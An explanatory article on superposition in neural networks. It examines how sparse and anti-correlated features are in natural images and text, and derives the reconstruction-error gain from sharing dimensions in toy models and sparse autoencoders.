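# Sparse features as a reason for superposition, and what changes when features are anti-correlated

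## Features, presence rates and shared neurons

A neural network turns its input into a series of lists of numbers, one list per layer. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and the length of the list is the layer's width, or its number of dimensions. In a language model, the width is small compared with the number of things worth distinguishing. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) compares more than fifty thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) with a hidden space of at most a few thousand dimensions. There are also topics, people, languages and tones of voice to represent. If each of these needed its own neuron, most could not be represented. But most of them are also absent from any one input, as a recipe for onion soup rarely mentions a dog.

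In superposition, a layer represents features along overlapping directions, typically more features than it has dimensions, and a later layer can still read them back. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small artificial networks that do this. The reason they gave is that features that share neurons seldom interfere with one another if few features are present at once. Whether this holds depends on how rare natural features are and how often they occur together.

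### What counts as a feature

A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "mentions a dog" or "is in French". It has a value on every input, which is zero when the property is absent. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and that seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network might pick up but no chemist has described yet. They settled, loosely, on the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular.

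How sparse features are depends a good deal on how they are defined. For example, the language of a text can be treated as a single feature, which isn't sparse because it has some value on every text. It can also be treated as a hundred yes-or-no features ("is in French", "is in Hindi"), nearly all of which are sparse because all but one are normally absent from any given text.

Most of this literature assumes that features correspond to directions. If a layer has m neurons, its activations form a vector h with m entries, and each feature i has a direction wᵢ, also with m entries. The activations are then a weighted sum of the directions,

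h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

where xᵢ is the value of feature i. The claim that trained networks work approximately like this goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state it in this form. The features can be very complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from feature values to activations, is linear.

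At most m directions can stand at right angles to one another, so if n is larger than m and no direction is zero, some of them must overlap, meaning that their inner product is not zero. The overlaps can be small, though. In high-dimensional spaces the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, which is one of the two mathematical facts that Elhage and colleagues offer to make superposition plausible. (The other is that sparse vectors survive compression.)

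### Presence and co-occurrence

The presence rate of a feature, p, is the fraction of inputs on which it is non-zero. Papers on toy models often give the sparsity, S = 1 − p, instead. If n features all have the same presence rate, an input contains np of them on average. For example, the main experiments in *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) use 10,000 features, and an average input contains 50 of them, so p is 0.005.

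The co-occurrence rate of two features, q, is the fraction of inputs on which both are present. If the features are independent and have the same presence rate p, then q = p², which is one input in 40,000 when p = 0.005. Two features are anti-correlated if q is lower than it would be for independent features with the same presence rates, and mutually exclusive if q = 0.

p and q are easy to confuse because they are linked when features are independent, but real features need not be independent. In a corpus that is half French and half Hindi, "is in French" and "is in Hindi" each have a presence rate of about a half, yet they rarely occur together. "Mentions Sherlock Holmes" and "mentions Dr Watson" are both rare in ordinary text, but where one occurs, the other is probably close by.

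In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) summarize the usual picture as a chain of inequalities: there are far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. The chain describes how many features are active on one input, but not which ones.

### Interference and decoders

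A decoder is a map that reads feature values back from the hidden vector h. The simplest one takes the inner product of h with the feature's own direction. Substituting the weighted sum for h gives

readout of feature i = |wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ

The first term is the signal. The second is interference, the part of the readout that comes from other features whose directions overlap with wᵢ. Each of these features contributes its overlap with wᵢ multiplied by its value. An absent feature has the value zero, so it contributes nothing, however much its direction overlaps. Features with lower presence rates therefore interfere less often.

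Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colour to show why it matters which features occur together. Red, green and blue are three vectors of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. A dark red (one third of full red, with no green or blue) lands on the same point as a medium salmon (full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue), because the salmon's green and blue parts cancel two thirds of its red. No decoder can separate two colours that share a point. If no input ever contains more than two of the three primaries, every point in the plane belongs to just one colour, but this excludes salmon and white, which need all three.

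Prieto and colleagues define superposition in terms of both the feature directions and the decoder, since recovery depends on both. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with another's in the set and some decoder accounts for at least a share 1 − ε of the variance of every feature, for a tolerance ε chosen in advance. They call it linear superposition if a linear decoder reaches that tolerance. Otherwise the decoder needs a non-linearity, most often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Some more elaborate decoders search for the sparsest set of feature values consistent with h, but a single layer of an ordinary network cannot run such a search.

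### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Researchers find such neurons throughout trained networks, and superposition is one explanation for them. But polysemanticity and superposition are not the same thing, as an example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows.

Suppose there are two neurons and two features, with feature 1 along the first neuron's axis and feature 2 along the second's, so each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, feature 1 points along (0.71, 0.71) and feature 2 along (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's activation is then 0.71(x₁ − x₂) and the second's is 0.71(x₁ + x₂), so both neurons have become polysemantic. The inner product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so taking the inner product of the hidden vector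 with feature 1's direction returns exactly x₁, whatever the value of x₂. The features don't interfere, and two dimensions still hold two features.

A list of the things a neuron responds to does not show that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, or even that any feature directions overlap. Shi and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance from a network's initialisation, even when it has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own.

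### The toy model

Most of the theory and many of the experiments use one small network, the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, or a close variant. The network must pass a list of feature values through a narrow layer and then reconstruct the list.

An input x is a list of n feature values, which one can imagine as the activations of a much larger network with one neuron per feature. Each xᵢ is zero with probability S and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The draws are independent, and in practice all features have the same S, so p = 1 − S for each. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice. In later papers, Guo and colleagues draw the non-zero values from between 0 and 2, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues allow only 0 and 1.

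A matrix W with m rows and n columns, m being smaller than n, then produces the hidden vector:

h = Wx

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. In the first experiments, n is 20 and m is 5. The hidden layer has no activation function, so applying any rotation to both h and W leaves the outputs unchanged. It is therefore more accurate to say that features in this model share dimensions than that they share neurons.

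To reconstruct the input, the model multiplies h by the transpose of W, adds a bias bᵢ for each feature and applies ReLU:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Because the model uses the transpose, it writes and reads each feature along the same direction, so it is clear which direction belongs to which feature. The baseline is a linear version of the model, identical except that it has no ReLU.

Training adjusts W and b to minimise a weighted squared error, which sums over all inputs and all features:

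L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, included because some features help more with a task than others. In the first experiments, each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before it, so the twentieth counts about a thousandth as much as the first. The loss penalises a model for dropping a feature and for letting interference into the outputs. When m is smaller than n and the features are independent, the model cannot entirely avoid both.

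For anti-correlated features, Elhage and colleagues change only the sampling. They group features into sets. With probability S the whole set is zero, and otherwise exactly one member, picked at random, takes a non-zero value, so the members are mutually exclusive. In a set of k features, each has a presence rate of (1 − S)/k instead of 1 − S. Moving from independent to exclusive features at a fixed S therefore lowers both p and q, and this comparison alone can't show which of the two made the difference.

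### What ReLU and a negative bias do

An antipodal pair is two features stored in opposite directions of one dimension, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If feature 1 has the value 0.8 and feature 2 is absent, the linear readouts are 0.8 and −0.8. The second readout is entirely interference, and because it is negative, ReLU sets it to zero, which makes both outputs exactly right. This relies on feature values never being negative. If they could be, −0.8 might be feature 2's actual value.

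Small positive interference needs the bias as well. Take two directions with a squared length of 1.1 and an inner product of 0.1, and give both features a bias of −0.1. When feature 1 alone is present with the value x₁, the readout for feature 2 is 0.1x₁ − 0.1, which is never above zero for x₁ up to 1, so ReLU removes it. The readout for feature 1 is 1.1x₁ − 0.1. That is correct at x₁ = 1, a little low at one half (0.45), and zero for anything below about 0.09. The bias has cut off the noise at some cost to the signal, and the extra length of the directions makes up for part of it. (For a feature that the model drops altogether the bias has a different use. It can be positive, so that the output equals the feature's average value.)

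Neither device helps much when both features of an antipodal pair are present. If feature 1 is 0.8 and feature 2 is 0.3, h is 0.5, and the model returns 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2.

### The compression argument

The gain from sharing is the fall in reconstruction error when features share dimensions, compared with giving some features a dimension each and dropping the rest. The argument that this gain is positive in real networks has four premises:

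1. The useful features outnumber the layer's dimensions.
2. Each of them is rarely present.
3. They occur together about as often as chance would have it.
4. The decoder can remove interference on absent features.

The first premise implies that a layer without overlaps has to drop some features, which causes an error whenever a dropped feature is present. The fourth implies that a layer with overlaps has errors mainly when features that share a dimension are present together. Under the second and third premises, this happens much less often than any one feature is present, since p² is far below p when p is small.

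Some of these ideas are older than the study of superposition. Compressed sensing guarantees that a list of n numbers, of which only k are non-zero, can be recovered from on the order of k log(n/k) random measurements. Guo and colleagues credit this result to David Donoho's 2006 work. Sparse coding describes each piece of data as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary, and Shi and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field's 1996 work for it.

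The premises can fail separately, and the following sections test each one. The third can fail in two ways, with opposite effects. If features occur together more often than chance, as fur, ears and eyes do in pictures of animals, storing them in opposite directions causes a lot of error even if each is rare. Opposite directions may cause little error, even for common features, when the features exclude one another and so occur together less often than chance. The argument also concerns only the lowest error a layer can reach when it has to reconstruct its features. It doesn't show that training finds the arrangement with that error, and a language model is trained to predict text, which may not require accurate reconstruction of every feature.

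## Observations of natural data: how sparse its features are

The compression argument depends on features being rarely present. Checking this directly would require a complete list of the world's features and how often each one occurs, which nobody has. Researchers instead have some general reasons to expect rarity, measurements on images and text, and sparse codes that algorithms have fitted to both. The sparse codes are the hardest to interpret, because the algorithms that find them reward sparsity.

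### Reasons to expect rare features

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) describe a scene as a long list of zeros and ones, where a one in position 42 might mean that the scene contains an elephant. They argue that the list is probably sparse, since an image shows only a few of all possible objects, but they give no count. They also concede that it is somewhat controversial to assume that the world generates images from a true list. More people accept the weaker view that features can be extracted from data, but on that view, how often a feature is present depends on the method of extraction.

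Feature frequencies also tend to have long tails. A few words, animals or surnames are common, and a great many are rare. The typical feature is therefore rare, but the few common ones may be more useful to a network than thousands of rare ones.

Another reason is that causes are local. An edge takes up a small part of a picture, and the sound of a slammed door takes up a small part of a recording. Olshausen and Field (1996) argue in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* that because the energy in an image sits in compact, localised structures, a fairly small number of descriptors from a much larger set should be enough to describe it.

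Some features apply only in certain contexts. Whether White has castled, for example, is relevant to chess games and almost nothing else. If one text in a thousand is about chess, every feature specific to chess has a presence rate of at most 0.001, however common it is in chess texts.

These observations are evidence about the presence rate p. They are much weaker evidence about the co-occurrence rate q, and the argument from context counts against independence. Suppose that one text in a thousand is about chess, and that 50 features are present in every chess text and absent everywhere else. Each feature then has p = 0.001. Any two of them occur together in one text in a thousand, whereas they would occur together in only one in a million if they were independent. Chess features and onion soup features, meanwhile, almost never occur together. Features that depend on context therefore come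 in blocks, with strong positive correlation within a block and nearly mutual exclusion between blocks. The basic toy model has neither pattern because it draws features independently.

### Natural images

The best-known experiment on natural images is by Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, also from 1996. They cut patches of 16 × 16 pixels out of ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest and approximated each patch I as a weighted sum of 192 small pictures, called basis functions:

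I ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + a₁₉₂φ₁₉₂

This has the same form as the weighted sum of feature directions in a hidden layer. The basis functions φᵢ are common to all patches, while the coefficients aᵢ differ from patch to patch. The algorithm adjusts both to minimise

(squared reconstruction error) + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

where λ sets the weight of the second term, σ is a scaling constant and S(x) = log(1 + x²). With this choice of S, one large coefficient costs less than several middling ones with the same sum of squares. The algorithm therefore looks for basis functions that describe a patch well with few large coefficients.

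The basis functions began as random patterns. After about 400,000 image presentations, the vast majority had become small oriented stripes and edges, each at its own place and scale. They resemble the patterns of light that make simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond (the cells' receptive fields). The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

Olshausen and Field measured how sparse the coefficients were by their kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is high when most values lie near zero and a few are very large. The coefficients had a kurtosis of 20 for the learned functions and 7.0 for the random ones. Their entropy fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits.

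Heavy tails also appear without fitting a sparse code. In *Statistics of Natural Images and Models*, Huang and Mumford (1999) calculated the difference in log brightness between horizontally adjacent pixels in about 4,000 photographs. The kurtosis of these differences was 17.43, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, although they warn that a few outliers can change this number a lot. A density proportional to exp(−|x/s|^α) fitted well with α = 0.55. (A Gaussian has α = 2, and smaller values mean a sharper peak and heavier tails.) The log brightness of single pixels had a kurtosis of only 4.56, so the same photographs look much sparser when described by pixel differences than by single pixels. Mumford has since stated more generally that any small filter whose weights sum to zero has heavy-tailed responses to pictures of the world, and that the histogram of responses stays the same if one averages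 and shrinks the pictures.

These kurtosis values can be converted to rough presence rates by assuming that a coefficient is exactly zero on a fraction 1 − p of patches and follows a Gaussian centred on zero on the rest. Its kurtosis is then 3/p. A kurtosis of 17.43 corresponds to p = 0.17, and Olshausen and Field's value of 20 corresponds to about 0.15, or 0.13 if they used the convention in which a Gaussian has kurtosis zero, so a local image feature is present on roughly one patch in seven. For the presence rate of 0.005 that Guo and colleagues used, the same formula gives a kurtosis of 600. The conversion is crude, since real coefficients are mostly small instead of zero, but it suggests that edges in small patches are considerably denser than the features of the usual toy models.

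Heavy tails could also arise because contrast varies between patches, from high in foliage to low in clear sky. Suppose a tenth of all patches have five times the contrast of the others, and a filter's responses are Gaussian within each group. The kurtosis of the mixture is then 16.5, close to what Huang and Mumford measured, even though no feature is ever absent. Sparse features would also produce heavy tails, so heavy tails alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

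The photographs also contain some evidence about co-occurrence. Huang and Mumford compared how strongly a coarse filter and a finer one respond to horizontal structure at the same place. A density proportional to exp(−√r) fitted the two responses x and y fairly well, where r = √(x² + y²). Under this density, a large x makes a large y more likely. Buccigrossi and Simoncelli had already observed that the expected size of the fine response grows roughly in proportion to the coarse one. An edge shows up at several scales at once, so features that describe it at different scales occur together more often than independent ones would. This goes against the third premise of the compression argument and makes sharing more harmful.

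### Words and the unit of observation

Words are a ready-made list of features for text. Zipf's law is the empirical finding that the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/r. If the frequency is 0.1/r, the most common word accounts for one word in ten and the thousandth for one in 10,000, and the frequencies add up to one for a vocabulary of about 12,400 words. Real vocabularies are larger and the law is only approximate, but this is close enough to show the orders of magnitude.

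The presence rate depends on how much text counts as one input. If every word is an independent draw, the chance that a text of L words contains the word of rank r at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.1/r)^L

which gives these presence rates:

| Rank of the word | Single word | Paragraph of 100 words | Document of 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
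| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The 1,000th most common word appears in one input in 10,000 if each input is a single word, but in nearly one in ten if each input is a document. In real text, uses of the same word cluster together, which lowers the rates for longer texts. If documents that contain this word use it four times on average, it appears in 2.5% of documents instead of 9.5%.

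Co-occurrence changes even more with the choice of input unit. If the input is a single word, any two different words are mutually exclusive, since a word can't be both "dog" and "leash". If the input is a document, two independent words of rank 1,000 occur together in about 0.9% of inputs, and closely related words such as "dog" and "leash" will occur together more often than independent words with the same presence rates. So the same two features can be mutually exclusive when the input is a word and positively correlated when it is a document.

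Both units matter for a language model, because it computes a new hidden vector at every token, and that vector also carries information about earlier tokens. The feature "the current word is *dog*" is present as often as the word itself, while "the text has mentioned a dog" has a rate closer to that of a paragraph or document mentioning one. Both features may be in the same layer. A network that receives a whole document at once, such as the bag-of-words autoencoder in a later section, has only the document rates. The rate also depends on the unit in images, since an edge at one particular place and angle is rare, but nearly all photographs contain edges somewhere.

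Texts have features besides their words, some of them less visible. To find these, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each entry in this set is called a latent. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, trained SAEs on three search models, which turn queries and documents into vectors to compare them. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and at most 16 could be active on any token, so the average latent was active on about 0.05% of tokens.

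The researchers fixed both numbers in advance, so that average is not a finding. They did not fix how activity spreads over the latents, which they report is roughly Zipfian across a collection of documents, much like word frequencies. They then used the latents in place of words in BM25, a classic search formula that gives more weight to terms found in few documents. On the two models that represent each document by a single vector, this worked better than the models' own scoring. Latents that fired at random would be unlikely to do this, so the long tail probably reflects something in the texts. Sparsity also depends on the unit of text, since a passage of 100 tokens can activate up to 1,600 latents, or 4.9% of the set.

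### Features that are usually present

Some useful features can't be rare. Every token has a position in its sentence, belongs to some language and plays some grammatical role. Most yes-or-no features for a single language, such as "is in Finnish", are rare, but "is a noun" is common by any reasonable count. Grammatical features like this are common and mostly mutually exclusive, unlike the rare, independent features in the compression argument.

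SAEs also learn latents that are active much of the time. Their density seems to come from the model's activations, though many researchers suspected that these latents were by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and counting a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of all the dense latents at layer 25 from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE did learn dense ones. Dense latents also persisted when SAEs were trained for longer.

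Sun and colleagues identified what many of these latents respond to. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. They point out that this information is always relevant, because a model must know how far into a sentence it is to predict a full stop. Others relate to parts of speech. Near the end of the network, some latents raise or lower the probability of tokens beginning with a certain letter. The one for T is active on 16% of tokens, and 99 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with T. Another group affects how spread out the model's predictions are. This is a property of the model's state, so a list of objects and topics would not include it.

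Few latents are dense. At layer 25, about 0.4% of latents lie largely along directions that have little direct effect on the predicted token. Three quarters of these are dense, and those make up 40% of all dense latents. Dense latents are therefore about 0.75% of the total, or about 120 in an SAE with 16,384 latents. But each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so the average token has at least 12 of them active.

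Many dense latents also come in antipodal pairs. Sun and colleagues use an antipodality score that is 1 when two latents point in exactly opposite directions, and most latents active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. An SAE's latent activations cannot be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. One can describe such a pair as two common, mutually exclusive features that share a dimension, or as one feature that is nearly always present and has a dimension to itself.

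### The objection that the method produces the sparsity

Olshausen and Field's algorithm penalizes every active coefficient, and an SAE either does the same or limits how many latents can be active. Sparse codes found this way are therefore weak evidence that the data is sparse. Even the random patterns reached a kurtosis of 7.0, which Olshausen and Field attribute to the penalty itself.

Some evidence partly answers the concern that training simply imposes the sparsity it appears to find. The sparsity penalty was the same for the random and the learned functions, so the rise from 7.0 to 20 presumably comes from something in the photographs. Olshausen and Field also tried the algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse parts (single pixels, gratings, and overlapping striped patches), and it recovered the parts. This means that the method can find sparse structure where it exists,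 but it doesn't rule out the method producing sparse features from data that has no such structure. Sun and colleagues also found dense latents, active on a third of all tokens, which should not survive training if it simply imposed sparsity on any data.

Even if the sparse features are really in the data, the network may not compute with them. Interpretability researchers have debated this deeper part of the objection online. For example, the first half of a network that draws animals on request might work out what to draw and describe it with fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The second half would then turn those numbers into a picture. Every number has a value for every animal, so none is sparse, and fifty dimensions can hold them all without overlap.

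An SAE with thousands of latents, trained on the layer that holds the fifty numbers, would probably learn "giraffe" and "elephant", since each request produces one animal and most animals are rare. A larger SAE might add "fat giraffe". These latents would be sparse, mutually exclusive and easy to understand, and there would be far more of them than dimensions. They would also satisfy the definition of superposition that Prieto and colleagues use, which requires only overlapping directions and a decoder that works. Yet nothing in the second half of the network uses "giraffe" as a variable. With the fifty numbers set to values suitable for a unicorn, the network would draw a unicorn, although its training data contained none and no latent stood for it.

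The general claim is that good summary variables are compositional, meaning they can take their values in any combination. Fifty numbers with just two settings each could describe 2⁵⁰ animals, or about 10¹⁵. Sparse variables are bad at this, because knowing that the animal is a giraffe rules out every other animal on the list. The entries therefore carry a lot of information about one another, and a network that is short of space has reason to compress them into a few dense variables. On this view, sparsity is a property of the world rather than of the network's summary of it.

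Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model does many jobs, such as chess, recipes, tax law and Hindi poetry, but roughly one at a time, whereas the drawing network does the same job on every input. Each job may have its own compact set of compositional variables, but all the jobs together would have far more variables than the layer has dimensions. A layer with a dimension for each variable would also waste most of its capacity on combinations that never occur, such as a chess position in a recipe. So the variables for different jobs share dimensions. They are sparse because most jobs are absent from any given input, even if all of a job's variables are active whenever it comes up.

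The reply is convincing about rarity, because it relies only on the fact that language models know about many unrelated things, most of which are irrelevant to any one text. It doesn't show that individual SAE latents are the variables a model uses. A large SAE may still devote a thousand latents to animals where the model has fifty variables, while a smaller one that also has to cover other subjects may do better by learning the fifty. The reply also replaces the compression argument's independent features with blocks of features, like those in the chess example. How much a layer gains from sharing then depends on whether the overlapping features belong to the same job, and are active together, or to different jobs, and are not.

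### Telling the data's features from the network's variables

A simple control is to randomise a network's weights, run the same data through it and train an SAE on the resulting activations. The random network has learned nothing, so any meaningful latents must come from the data or from the sparsity that the SAE imposes. Latents that appear only with the trained weights reflect something the network has learned, though they are not necessarily variables that later layers use.

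Testing whether a model uses a latent requires an intervention, usually steering, which means adding the latent's direction to the activations and observing how the output changes. But a latent can pass this test for the wrong reason. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a latent that detects a single word typical of written-out reasoning. It is more active on texts with reasoning than those without, and steering with it makes the model produce the word more often, although it carries no information about the reasoning itself. The paper's theoretical analysis attributes this to the penalty on activity, which favours a simple cue that always recurs over variation spread across many dimensions, even when the SAE has the directions to represent that variation.

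A more demanding test, suggested by the unicorn example, is to set the supposed variables to a combination that never occurs in the data and check whether the output is correct for that combination. If it is, the network computes with those variables rather than with a list of combinations from the data. If only familiar combinations work, the sparse list is the better description.

Sun and colleagues used a steering experiment to test whether a direction has the same meaning in every context. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, they found antipodal pairs of dense latents that seem to follow whatever a text is about. In one text, one latent of a pair was active on facts about casinos and the other on a search for a buyer. In another text, the same two were active on healthcare and a press conference. The researchers steered the model towards one latent or the other, and a second language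 model judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs that responded best, the judgement was "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

Sun and colleagues caution that these directions may have a general meaning that nobody has recognised. If they don't, the model uses the same dimension for different pairs of ideas in different texts. "Casino" and "healthcare" would then be rare features that share a dimension, as defenders of SAEs would expect, but the latent on that dimension would be dense and have no fixed meaning.

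## Theory for independent features: how presence rates set the gain

Related features, such as those for chess, occur together in groups, so independence describes natural data poorly. Assuming independence does make the gain from sharing easy to calculate, because the presence rate p then determines how often any two features occur together.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which a layer has one dimension for two independent features. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The encoder W = [1, −1] makes the features an antipodal pair, with h = x₁ − x₂. The decoder returns ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2.

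Both outputs are correct if at most one feature is present. If both are present, h is 0, as it is for an empty input, so the decoder returns two zeros instead of two ones, and the squared error is 2. Both features are present with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p².

The alternative is to give the dimension to feature 1 and drop feature 2. A decoder that always reads feature 2 as zero has an expected error of p. Shi and colleagues point out that predicting the feature's average value is better, since it reduces the error to the variance, p(1 − p). Sharing beats the zero prediction when p is below 1/2 and the average prediction when p is below 1/3.

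| p | Sharing, 2p² | Dropping one, p(1 − p) | Sharing with a tuned bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.0198 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.222 |

The threshold of 1/3 slightly favors dropping a feature over sharing, because it allows a tuned bias for the dropped feature but none for the shared ones. The last column gives the shared features a tuned bias too. If both outputs of the antipodal pair get a bias b, and the squared length of each direction shrinks to 1 − b, the decoder still reconstructs inputs with one feature present exactly. When h is 0, it now returns b for each feature, a compromise between the correct outputs for "neither" and "both". The best b is the probability that both are present given that h is 0, and the error becomes 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²). This is smaller than p(1 − p) for every p below 1/2, but only slightly smaller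 at p = 0.4.

Sharing removes a larger fraction of the error as features become rarer, from 78% at p = 0.1 to 98% at p = 0.01. But the absolute gain, which is p − 3p² without the tuned bias, peaks at p = 1/6 and falls towards zero as p decreases further, because dropping a feature that almost never occurs adds very little error. A layer therefore gains almost nothing from a single pair of very rare features and needs a great many such pairs for a large total gain.

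The thresholds also depend on the feature values and on importance. If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the original toy model, two features that occur together often differ in size, and the larger one is partly recovered. The expected error of the plain antipodal pair is then p²/3, and sharing beats the average prediction up to p = 4/7. If instead the features are present-or-absent but feature 2 is only a tenth as important as feature 1, sharing with the plain decoder has lower error only below p = 1/12, because every collision also adds error on the more important feature.

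### Why a linear decoder gains nothing

With the same antipodal pair, the best linear estimates are p + h/2 for feature 1 and p − h/2 for feature 2. When only feature 1 is present, these give p + 0.5 and p − 0.5, which are both wrong by about a half. Shi and colleagues measure the quality of a readout by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for. For the linear decoder, R² is exactly 1/2 at every p. Rarity doesn't help, because the linear decoder makes mistakes whenever either feature is present alone, so its errors become rarer only as fast as the features do. The ReLU decoder has R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01.

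If two features each lose half their variance, their total error is p(1 − p), the same as from dropping one of them. More generally, when a layer with m dimensions stores n independent features that each have variance σ², every linear decoder leaves an error of at least (n − m)σ², the same as dropping n − m features and predicting their averages. For a decoder that must read each feature along that feature's own direction, with all directions of length 1, Shi and colleagues give a larger lower bound of σ²n(n − m)/m. With 10,000 features in 500 dimensions, this bound is 190,000σ², whereas a layer that stored nothing and always predicted the averages would have an error of only 10,000σ².

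A decoder that is too powerful makes the question trivial in the other direction. With W = [1, 2], the hidden value h is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value corresponds to one combination of the two features, so a lookup table recovers both exactly however common they are. A single ReLU can't do this, because feature 1 has to come out as 0, 1, 0, 1 as h increases, and a ReLU's output can't rise and then fall. The calculations for sharing are informative only because they restrict the decoder to what one layer of a network can compute.

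### The loss, by number of features present

For more than two features, Elhage and colleagues split the toy model's loss by how many features an input contains:

L = Sⁿ L₀ + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿ Lₙ

Here Lₖ is the sum of the average losses for all patterns with exactly k features present. L₀ is the loss on empty inputs, Σᵢ ReLU(bᵢ)², so it only penalises positive biases. As S approaches 1 with n fixed, each term is smaller than the one before by a factor of about 1 − S, so the L₀ and L₁ terms dominate.

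With zero biases and equal importance, an input that contains only feature i, at the value xᵢ, contributes

xᵢ² [(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ)²]

The first part is the error on the feature that is present, which is zero if the feature's direction has length 1. The second is the interference on all the absent features. ReLU removes every negative overlap from this sum, so negative interference adds no error when only one feature is present. In the linear model, the second part would be the sum of (wⱼ·wᵢ)², where a negative overlap adds as much error as a positive one of the same size.

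In m dimensions, at most 2m non-zero directions can have overlaps that are all zero or negative, and m antipodal pairs reach that limit. A layer can therefore store two features per dimension with no error on inputs that contain one feature. With more than 2m features, some overlaps must be positive, and the layer needs negative biases to suppress the interference they cause.

Inputs with two or more features produce errors even without positive overlaps, because the features that are present interfere with each other. Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, like red, green and blue in the colour example, have pairwise overlaps of −1/2. With these directions, a single feature at the value 1 is recovered exactly. Two features at 1 both come out as 1/2, and three at 1 cancel, so all come out as 0.

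How often a non-empty input contains just one feature depends on the number of features as well as on p. With 20 features, as in the first toy-model experiments, the share is 31% at p = 0.1, 91% at p = 0.01 and 99% at p = 0.001. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, where an average input contains 50 features, inputs with just one practically never occur. L₁ therefore dominates only when np is small, which is a much stronger condition than small p and probably doesn't hold for any layer in a language model.

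The argument still partly holds for larger layers, because a feature receives interference only from features whose directions overlap with its own. Elhage and colleagues note that if each feature overlaps with just a few others, compounding interference is less likely and the one-feature term matters more. In the extreme case, antipodal pairs, each feature overlaps with only one other. Suppose 500 dimensions hold 1,000 present-or-absent features in such pairs, with p = 0.1. An average input contains 100 features, but the pairs don't affect one another, so the two-feature calculation applies to each pair separately. The total error is 500 × 0.02 = 10. Dropping half the features would give an error of 500 × 0.09 = 45.

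### When every feature overlaps with every other

Pairing features allows at most two per dimension. A layer that stores twenty per dimension must have both positive and negative overlaps between features, and the simplest way to study these overlaps is to choose the feature directions at random.

Suppose all directions have length 1. The overlap of two random directions in m dimensions is zero on average, and its square averages 1/m. If the features are present-or-absent, feature j adds (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ to the readout of feature i, which has a variance of p(1 − p)(wᵢ·wⱼ)². Because the features are independent, the variances add up:

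variance of the interference = p(1 − p) Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≈ np/m

where the approximation is for small p. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use a bound on the same sum in their analysis of random inputs. Careful placement of the directions helps surprisingly little. For 10,000 features in 500 dimensions, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to about 20 if the directions are random, and to 19 if they are spread as evenly as possible.

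For a layer of this size, the estimate gives:

| p | Features present on average | Variance of the interference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.005 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2 | 1.4 |

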